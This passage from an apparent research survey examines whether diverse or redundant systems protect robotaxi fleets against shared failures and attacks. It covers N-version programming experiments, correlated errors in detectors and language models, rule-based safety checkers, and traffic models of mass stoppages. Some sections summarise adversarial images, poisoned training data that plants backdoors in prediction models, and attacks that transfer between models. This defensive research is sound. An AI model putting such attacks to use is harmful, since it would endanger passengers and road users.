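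A backup is still worth having in this example. Three programs that vote would give a wrong answer on 2.8 inputs in 10,000, compared with 10 in 10,000 for one program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. For the failure rates in this example, that share is about 72%.

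An attacker changes the odds by choosing the inputs. If every input is hard, two programs fail together one time in 100 instead of one in 10,000. Voting can make failure more likely on inputs that mislead most programs. If an altered scene fools 60% of the possible programs, it fools a majority vote of three about 65% of the time.

The formula assumes that all the programs come from the same group of programmers using similar methods. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended it to programs developed by different methods, A and B:

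chance that both fail = E[θA] × E[θB] + covariance of θA and θB

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two methods fail together less often than independence predicts. If method B also failed on 1% of inputs, but a different 1%, the two programs in the example would never fail together. Littlewood reached a similar result in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* for hardware whose chance of failure varies with its surroundings. For instance, heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time but affects radar much less.

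### One missile program, written 75 times

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write their own version of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

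The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistake. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had rewritten after earlier researchers found ambiguities in it.

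Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded only that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent, not that they are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Combining five coding tools, 23 AI models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

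Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Using different tools did little to prevent programs from failing on the same tests. The researchers compared every pair of programs that had each failed at least once. Among pairs from different tools, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) among pairs from the same tool.

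Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, but nearly a third of the groups still failed at least once. The published figures are consistent with 18 programs sharing the same 419 failures, in which case any two of them in a group would outvote a correct third program.

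Cost used to be a strong objection to this approach. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs. A robotaxi company would save less than this suggests, because a second driving model also needs training and road testing.

It is even harder to prove that two reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. Suppose each of two driving systems fails in one hour out of 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving continuously would take more than 11 years, on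 average, to produce one such event.

### Different detectors and altered images

Learned models don't follow a written specification, so their shared mistakes may have other causes, such as similar designs or the same training data. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared object detectors on images from a driving simulator, counting missed objects, wrong labels and detections of objects that weren't there. The table shows four of their pairs. The average error of one detector and the error expected if the two failed independently are calculated from their published scores.

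| Pair of detectors | Average error of one detector | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n and YOLOv11n | 20% | 15% | 4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 19% | 15% | 4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| FCOS and YOLOv11n | 18% | 7% | 3% |

The YOLO detectors are different generations of one family. When one was wrong about an object, the other was also wrong roughly three quarters of the time. For the two pairs with unrelated designs, the figure was about 40%. A different design therefore removed much of the overlap, but these pairs still failed together about twice as often as independent detectors would.

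Using different detectors also reduced errors more than adding cameras. One detector with one camera got 19% of objects wrong. With five cameras, the same detector got 10% of objects wrong in every view. When five different detectors shared one camera, only 4% of objects had wrong results from all five.

Those percentages are upper limits for any vote, because a vote can also reject a correct answer. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single detector scored 0.588, a vote among four detectors scored 0.609, and a vote among five scored 0.559. Combining five cameras by the same kind of vote lowered the score from 0.522 to 0.374. The test scored every camera against the objects visible from the centre, which put the side cameras at a disadvantage.

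*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) included an attacker, which Nagao and Machida did not. The researchers slightly altered pictures of traffic signs and showed them to three image classifiers of different designs. Under the strongest attack on the main dataset, the individual classifiers identified between 42% and 51% of signs correctly. A majority vote was correct for 62%, compared with 98% on unaltered pictures.

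On the first set of signs, the vote was clearly more accurate than any single model, but it was still wrong about almost four signs in ten. On a second set, a plain majority vote was right about 90.6% of the altered pictures, slightly below the best single model's 92.2%. A vote can score lower than its best model because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

Gao and colleagues also gave more weight to confident answers and to models with a better safety record. On the main dataset, this weighting barely changed the number of correct readings under attack, but it changed which mistakes the system made. Misreadings in one of the paper's two serious categories fell from 324 to 48. This helps a planner because mistaking one warning sign for another is less dangerous than reading a speed limit of 20 as 70.

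For trajectory prediction, the closest evidence comes from transfer tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which attacks built on simpler models had much less effect on Trajectron++. A vote among models that differ in this way might resist an attacker who had developed the attack on only one of them. An attacker who knew every model could search for a path that made most of them predict wrongly at once, which would be a much harder test of the vote.

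### Similar behaviour across developers

Evidence from language models suggests that buying the second model from another company may not be enough to make it different. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded sensibly to the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left.

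The more capable two models were, the more similar this remaining behaviour tended to be. Whether both came from the same company made no significant difference. For N models with average correlation ρ, each with variance σ², the variance of their average is:

variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as the number of models grows. In this experiment, averaging any number of models would have left at least about half the variance of a single one.

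Similar behaviour was harmless, even useful, when the models had accurate information. In a simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. Ross and colleagues then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming that the true value was overstated. When language models did all the trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Each market used copies of one model, so this part of the experiment shows how a shared false input affects identical agents, but not whether a mixture of models would have resisted it.

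*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that language models' mistakes are also becoming more correlated as the models improve. These results make it risky to assume that two excellent driving models from different companies will have different weaknesses.

These results are still weak evidence about cars. The 21 pairs that Ross and colleagues compared came from only seven models, so one or two unusual models could have influenced the result. The researchers leave open whether the result holds outside finance. Driving companies also use different sensors and train on private recordings, so their models could differ more than language models trained on much the same public text.

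When Li and colleagues fine-tuned published image models for several unrelated tasks, models built on one family of starting models made fewer errors than those built on another, whatever the task. Two driving companies that adapt the same vision-language model could therefore end up with some of the same weaknesses, even if they never exchange driving data.

### Four designs compared

An operator can add diversity inside each car or between cars. The table compares four ways to do it.

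| Design | What it still shares | Main cost | Manipulation it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several learned models that vote | Sensors, and often training data | Training, testing and running every model | An altered scene or backdoor that misleads only a minority of the models |
| Separate sensor channels | The scene, the weather and often the developer's labels | More sensors and more disagreements | An attack on one type of sensor |
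| Rule-based safety checker | Usually the perception stage | Extra braking if its settings are cautious | A false forecast or bad plan that would bring the car too close to another |
| Different models across the fleet | Maps, servers and remote assistance | Duplicate testing and repairs | A flaw or faulty update that affects only one model |

None of these designs would reliably stop an intruder who sends a believable command from the fleet's own server. Someone who can tamper with updates could also disable both the main system and its backup if the updates for both arrive in the same file. Separate files, signed with separate keys by separate staff, would make that harder.

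### Several models that vote

The voting rule determines which attack is easiest. With three detectors, an operator could set the car to react to an object when any one of them reports it, when at least two do, or only when all three do.

| Detectors that must report an object | Detectors an attacker must fool to hide a real object | Detectors an attacker must fool to create a false one |
|---|---|---|
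| Any one | 3 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

Reacting to a report from any single detector protects best against collisions, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to block a street by causing needless stops. Requiring two of three detectors to agree is a compromise, and it works only if an attack that fools one detector doesn't usually fool a second.

Forecasts are harder to vote on than objects, because two models can make different forecasts that are both reasonable. As with randomized smoothing, averaging the forecasts could produce a path that no driver would take. The planner could instead prepare for every forecast, but a single corrupted model could then make the car brake.

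Voting is a weak defence against poisoned data if all the models learn from the same recordings. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used one prediction model to design their poisoned scenes, and training on those scenes also created backdoors in several other models. To protect against this, the developer would need to train at least some of the models on data from separate sources, which costs far more than training several designs on one dataset.

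### Separate sensor channels

In this design, each channel has its own sensors and perception software. One channel might use cameras and the other radar and lidar. An attack with false laser signals would corrupt only the lidar channel. In ordinary sensor fusion, by contrast, one model may combine all the data, and a corrupted sensor can outweigh the others.

With only two channels, a disagreement doesn't reveal which one is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that dealt with this problem. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Swedish railways also used two programs to control signals near Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the signals red.

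On a railway, a red signal is a safe response to a disagreement because trains are expected to wait at one. A robotaxi that stopped at every disagreement would block traffic, and disagreements are common. In simulator tests by Nagao and Machida, five different detectors were all correct on only 63% of objects. A car would need a milder response, such as slowing down while it collects more evidence, and would have to ignore disagreements that don't affect its path.

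Separate channels can still make the same mistake about what a scene means. Both may detect every traffic cone correctly but fail to recognise that the cones close the lane. If the same staff labelled the training data for both channels, a wrong labelling rule would affect both.

### Rule-based safety checkers

A rule-based checker tests the planned path against fixed formulas instead of another learned model. Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published a well-known set of such rules in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the minimum gap to the car ahead:

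minimum gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the autonomous car's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead and t is the response time. The formula allows for the autonomous car accelerating at rate a before it responds, then braking at rate b, while the car ahead brakes at up to B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), t is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is about 40 metres.

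The rule doesn't need a forecast, because it assumes that the car ahead may brake hard. If a manipulated prediction model forecast that the car ahead would keep moving, and the planner followed too closely as a result, the checker would still detect that the gap was too small. A backdoor in the prediction model or planner wouldn't affect the rule either, because the rule is a formula that wasn't learned from data.

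But if the checker gets the gap and speeds from the main perception stage, an attack that makes a gap of 30 metres look like 50 will lead it to the wrong answer, even though its calculation is correct. If perception misses the car ahead altogether, the checker has no gap to test. The parked-car attack by Lou and colleagues could cause a similar problem, because it corrupts the car's position and heading before either the prediction model or the checker receives them.

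A checker with its own simple sensor, such as a radar that measures the distance ahead, would avoid part of this problem. It would cover less of the road than the main system, but it would need to check only a few things. The checker's settings also affect the minimum gap. If the engineers assume weaker braking by their own car, with b at 3 instead of 4, the gap in the example rises from 40 to about 59 metres. Other drivers would often move into a gap that long, and the autonomous car would have to slow down again.

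Ghanem proposes a test that could show whether a checker shares the main system's weaknesses. His paper is about software security, but the calculation would work for driving:

ratio = share of the main system's own mistakes that the checker misses ÷ share of separately planted mistakes that it misses

The ratio compares how often a checker misses the driving model's real mistakes with how often it misses mistakes that engineers planted. A ratio of 1 suggests that the checker and the model fail independently. If the checker missed 30% of real mistakes but only 5% of planted ones, the ratio would be 6, and tests with planted mistakes would greatly overstate how well the checker works. To measure protection against attacks, the engineers would need to include mistakes the model makes in manipulated scenes among the real ones.

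### Different models across one fleet

In a mixed fleet, one flaw disables fewer cars, as in the beta-factor example with two models. But no single car gains a backup, so the mix doesn't protect a passenger whose car has the flawed model.

When a fleet is split between two models, the number of cars an attack stops depends on how often both models fail in the same situation. Suppose half the cars that pass an altered scene run model A and half run model B. If the scene stops every model A car and 40% of the model B cars, it stops 70% of all the cars. If it stops only 10% of the model B cars, the total is 55%.

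The cheapest way to vary the models in a fleet is to keep an older version in some cars. This protects against a mistake that developers introduced in the newest version, and keeps some cars working while the operator investigates. It probably protects much less against altered scenes. The three generations of YOLO detectors made largely the same errors, and attacks in the tests by Cao and colleagues transferred well between versions of one prediction model. An older version may also contain the same backdoor, as with rollback.

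Two unrelated models would give better protection but would divide the operator's testing and road experience between them. Before putting the second model on the road, the operator could check whether it is different enough from the first by running both on the same recorded and manipulated scenes and counting how often they fail together.

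## Traffic simulations and ways to limit how many vehicles stop

If an operator runs two models or splits its servers, one fault stops fewer cars. Simulations suggest that this would reduce a city's traffic disruption more than proportionally, because drivers can steer around a few scattered cars, but a larger number can close the road completely.

### How stopped cars close a road

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated hackers suddenly disabling many cars at once. They stopped randomly chosen cars in place on a three-lane road and let the other drivers go around them where possible. Traffic came to a complete halt in about 85% of the runs. The runs covered every case from no disabled cars to all of them, so this figure isn't a forecast.

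The road closed when stopped cars happened to line up almost side by side across all the lanes, which physicists call percolation. An ordinary jam builds up slowly behind an obstacle, but a row of stopped cars closes the road immediately, however light the traffic, and blocks emergency vehicles too.

The researchers derived a formula for how often this happens. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because a third car then has no room to change lanes between them. If s is that distance and L is the length of the road, the chance that a given pair does this is:

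p = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

For a road with ℓ lanes and n stopped cars in each lane:

chance that the road is closed = 1 − (1 − p^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ)

The last exponent, n^ℓ, is the number of ways to pick one stopped car from each lane. On one kilometre of two-lane road, the chance p that a given pair blocks the road is about 2.8%. Six stopped cars per lane make 36 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is about 64% (the paper's text gives about 60%). With three per lane, there are only 9 pairs and the chance falls to about 22%.

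| Stopped cars per lane on one kilometre | One lane | Two lanes | Three lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 100% | 64% | 15% |
| 12 | 100% | 98% | 74% |

These figures strengthen the case for smaller failure domains. In the beta-factor example, splitting a fleet between two models made shared failures smaller but more frequent, so the average number of stopped cars stayed the same. The average number of road closures, however, would fall. Two separate failures that each stop three cars per lane would close the two-lane road 0.45 times on average, compared with 0.64 times for one failure that stops six per lane. Six failures of one car per lane would close it only 0.17 times. This advantage disappears if the same attack hits every group at once.

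Vivek and colleagues also checked the formula against recordings of real traffic from a project funded by the US Department of Transportation. They picked cars at random from the recordings, treated them as disabled and counted how often those cars would have blocked the road. The results matched the formula very closely, which suggests that real drivers are spread out randomly enough for the formula to work. The recordings can't show how other drivers would react, because nobody disabled the cars.

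### From one road to Manhattan

The researchers next applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They calculated each street's probability of closure from its length and number of lanes, then closed streets at random with those probabilities. With few disabled cars, only small pockets of the city were cut off. At about 13 disabled vehicles per kilometre per lane, the network broke into pieces of similar size, and at about 20 almost every street was closed.

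Access to hospitals and fire stations changed in the same way. Below 10 disabled vehicles per kilometre per lane, people could still reach these services from nearly everywhere. Once the network broke up, access fell sharply.

Thirteen vehicles per kilometre per lane is about 10% of the number that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30% of the vehicles in moderate traffic. Each of the four largest carmakers made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimate that disabling one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the street network.

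With fewer than about 2,500 disabled vehicles, over 95% of street connections stayed open. But in one run with 2,500 disabled vehicles, the closures were concentrated in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park, where more than 70% of the roads were blocked.

Robotaxi fleets are still below that number in every city. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area during the December 2025 blackout, and the Bay Area is much larger than Manhattan. If all of them had stopped, they would probably have blocked some streets without cutting parts of the region off from each other. Passenger cars that run one supplier's driving system could reach the threshold sooner, because carmakers sell far more of them.

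### What the simulations leave out

Vivek and colleagues place the disabled cars at random, but robotaxis gather where passengers want them. In San Francisco, many also stopped at dark traffic lights. The Manhattan calculation ignores junctions, which the researchers estimate affects only about one junction in the city. That estimate is reasonable if cars stop at random points, but not if they stop because they have reached a junction, where they can also block the cross street. The formula could also be too pessimistic, because some robotaxis would pull over to the kerb and leave their lane open.

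The disabled cars in the model never restart, and no police officer or tow truck moves them. The Manhattan result therefore describes the first minutes after a mass failure better than the hours that follow.

*Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) examines how the jam spreads. On a simulated grid of 25 junctions, blocking one road cut about 6% of routes at first, but the queue then spilled into neighbouring roads until the whole grid stopped. In a calculation for Boston at rush hour, stopped vehicles filled half the city's road space within two to four hours. The Boston figure assumes the attacker chooses which roads to block. The model also adds drivers to the jam if their route is blocked, whereas many real drivers would turn around. Even so, it suggests that an operator could prevent much of the later disruption by clearing the first cars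 quickly.

Automated cars can also relieve a jam if they keep moving. *Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles* (2023) simulated a junction where all the traffic lights fail. With only human drivers, gridlock formed within 15 minutes. When half the vehicles were automated and had learned to coordinate, no congestion appeared. Unlike some of Waymo's cars in San Francisco, the simulated cars didn't need anyone's permission to cross.

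None of these simulations models a commercial robotaxi fleet with its real routes, depots and recovery crews. There seems to be no published study that does, so nobody can yet give a reliable threshold for a given fleet and city.

### When a safe stop becomes a hazard

European regulations require an automated car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it can't continue driving. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress that this condition is only the least risky state available to the car at that moment and isn't necessarily safe. They list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including software errors, lost radio connections and cyberattacks on traffic management systems. Several of these could affect many cars at once.

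The rules contain much less detail on how a car should start moving again. EU rules allow this only after the car's own checks, a human operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. One international standard always requires a human to be involved. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed instructions for the steps between stopping and restarting, and none at all for removing a car whose fault remains. They write about privately owned cars, but robotaxi operators face the same problem with many more vehicles at once.

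Stopping usually lowers one car's risk of a crash, but when hundreds stop together, each makes the others harder to deal with. A second stopped car can block the lane that drivers were using to get around the first, and both wait for the same staff. Stopped cars can also delay the tow trucks sent to collect them. This happened in heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, when several robotaxis stalled and some took three to four hours to remove, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

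Remote assistance is especially vulnerable because a small team can normally support a large fleet. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) describes how to calculate staffing with the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to estimate how often callers have to wait. He assumes each car needs help once every 397 hours, based on Waymo's 2018 test record in California, and each request takes five minutes.

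At those rates, the invented fleet of 1,000 cars would make about 2.5 requests an hour. The average workload is:

2.5 requests an hour × 1/12 of an hour each = 0.21 people

With two people on duty, the Erlang C formula gives a 2% chance that a request has to wait if requests arrive independently. If all 1,000 cars requested help at once, the same two people would need almost 42 hours to answer them.

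According to Goodall, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could handle ordinary requests if automated systems did all the driving in the United States. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, so the entire national workforce couldn't remotely drive all of Boston's vehicles at once.

### Smaller groups and earlier warnings

An operator can limit the effects of a server failure by dividing its cars among several servers. Vivek and colleagues estimate that if a city's connected cars were split among 20 separate networks, hacking one network would have less than a 10% chance of fragmenting the city.

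Separate regional servers don't by themselves reduce the number of cars that stop on each street. If San Francisco and Los Angeles have their own servers, an intruder in San Francisco's can't stop the cars in Los Angeles but can still stop every car in San Francisco at once. To do that, the operator also has to divide the cars within each city. The servers need separate passwords and administrators too, or one stolen login could open them all.

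The operator also has to notice quickly when several cars share a problem. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a control centre where remote operators help individual vehicles while a fleet manager monitors error messages from all the vehicles and ranks their requests. Someone who sees only one car at a time could easily mistake a fleet-wide fault for a series of unrelated problems.

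Software could raise the alarm automatically when five or more of the 1,000 cars request help within the same ten minutes. At Goodall's rates, the chance of that many independent requests in any ten-minute period is about 1 in 13,000, so the alarm would go off by chance only about once in three months. Chance alarms would be even rarer if the software counted only requests with the same error. The alarm would miss cars that drive badly without detecting a fault.

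City officials could look for signs of a mass stoppage without the operator's data. Vivek tested an index for Boston that counts places where traffic moves at less than a quarter of the speed limit. Over one day in November 2020, the index peaked around rush hour. No attack happened that day, so the test shows what normal traffic looks like but not how soon the index would reveal a mass stoppage.

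Suspending service early keeps more cars from getting stuck. If cars stop at a steady rate, suspending service in half the time halves the number of stuck cars. In the two-lane example, this would cut the chance of a closed road from 64% to 22%. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its San Francisco service as soon as its cars began having problems. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. Waymo replied that most active trips had finished before the cars returned to depots or pulled over, and that it had coordinated closely with city officials throughout.

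### Getting stopped cars out of the road

A car that loses its server should still be able to leave the traffic lane using its own sensors and software. Kröger and Brettin think it is technically feasible for the driving system to support the human operator more, or even replace the operator in some cases. They also discuss letting a partly faulty car "limp" to a better position, for instance by driving slowly under tighter restrictions. But they think outside help will remain essential, at least while these cars are new.

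How well a car can move itself to the roadside depends on what the attacker has changed. If the attacker has only cut the connection, the driving software still works and can move the car. If the driving model contains a backdoor, the operator may not want that model to move the car. A simple fallback program that the developer built separately would be safer, provided the attacker couldn't change it through the same update.

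Spare remote-assistance staff would help cars that can drive but need advice. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) puts Waymo's remote-assistance team at about 70 people in the United States and the Philippines. If 800 cars each needed five minutes of help, 70 people would take nearly an hour, and cars in every other city would have to wait. Waymo says it has increased its capacity to add staff in a crisis but hasn't given figures.

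Extra staff are also likely to make mistakes if they have little practice. Kröger and Brettin warn that remote operators can go suddenly from monotonous monitoring to intense work, perhaps with incomplete information about the car. Wrong answers are dangerous too. Blasting News reports that, according to US crash investigators, a remote assistant told a Waymo car to pass a school bus whose lights were flashing.

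Cars that can't move need someone to drive or tow them. Waymo has its own roadside team, works with local towing companies and claims to have trained more than 30,000 emergency responders. It declined to say how often people have had to step in. In one case in Redwood City, California, a highway patrol officer drove a Waymo car off a freeway to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. If each removal took that long, ten crews would need five hours to clear 100 cars. Crews could work faster if the stopped cars were close together, but traffic could also keep crews from reaching them.

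### Permits, drills and rival fleets

After the Wuhan stoppage, Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) observed that no country, including China, seemed to have a widely adopted plan for all of a city's robotaxis stopping at once. Koopman and Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, propose extra permits for large fleets that would require operators to show they can handle large-scale failures.

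In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman explains why a high success rate isn't enough. If 98% of 1,000 cars handle a citywide power cut correctly, 20 still get into trouble. In the report carried by the Cyprus Mail, he also argues that regulators should demand proof that a fleet can cope with an earthquake.

Waymo responded to the blackout by changing how its cars handle power cuts. That should prevent the same failure, but it doesn't show what Waymo would do if a different fault stopped most of its cars.

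Fleet size is easy to check but is only a rough measure of the danger. A thousand cars spread across a metropolitan area are less likely to close a road than a thousand in one business district. A permit could instead depend on how many cars one fault can stop in the same area and how quickly the operator can remove them. An operator with a large fleet would then have a reason to divide it into separate groups, so that one fault stops fewer cars.

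Law professors Smith and Wansley, in *Regulating Robotaxis*, oppose limits on how many vehicles a company may deploy. They worry that such limits could protect Waymo from new competitors, and they see competition as a defence against cyberattacks. If hackers disable one company's fleet, another could carry the stranded passengers. Companies with different security systems would also be harder to disrupt at the same time.

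This argument is strongest when rivals divide the existing traffic between them. If two companies each have three cars per lane on the two-lane road, an attack on one has a 22% chance of closing the road, compared with 64% if a single company runs all six. But if a second company adds six cars of its own, an attack on the first still has a 64% chance of closing the road. Competition also gives less protection if both companies buy their driving system from the same supplier.

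Smith and Wansley do support safety permits, so their position is compatible with a version of Koopman and Cummings' proposal that sets conditions instead of a maximum. They also want companies to take part in simulated emergencies, with lost connections, staff shortages and unusual road conditions, as an audit of their emergency plans. They would require the industry to keep enough cars available for evacuations, but a larger fleet would create more obstacles if a fault stopped it during an evacuation.

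EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new state rules that require licences and emergency response plans for autonomous fleets. In a July 2026 letter, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California to make companies keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, change routes and service during emergencies, share live data with the city, and prove through testing that their cars can handle large public events. Waymo had not commented on the letter when CBS News published its report.
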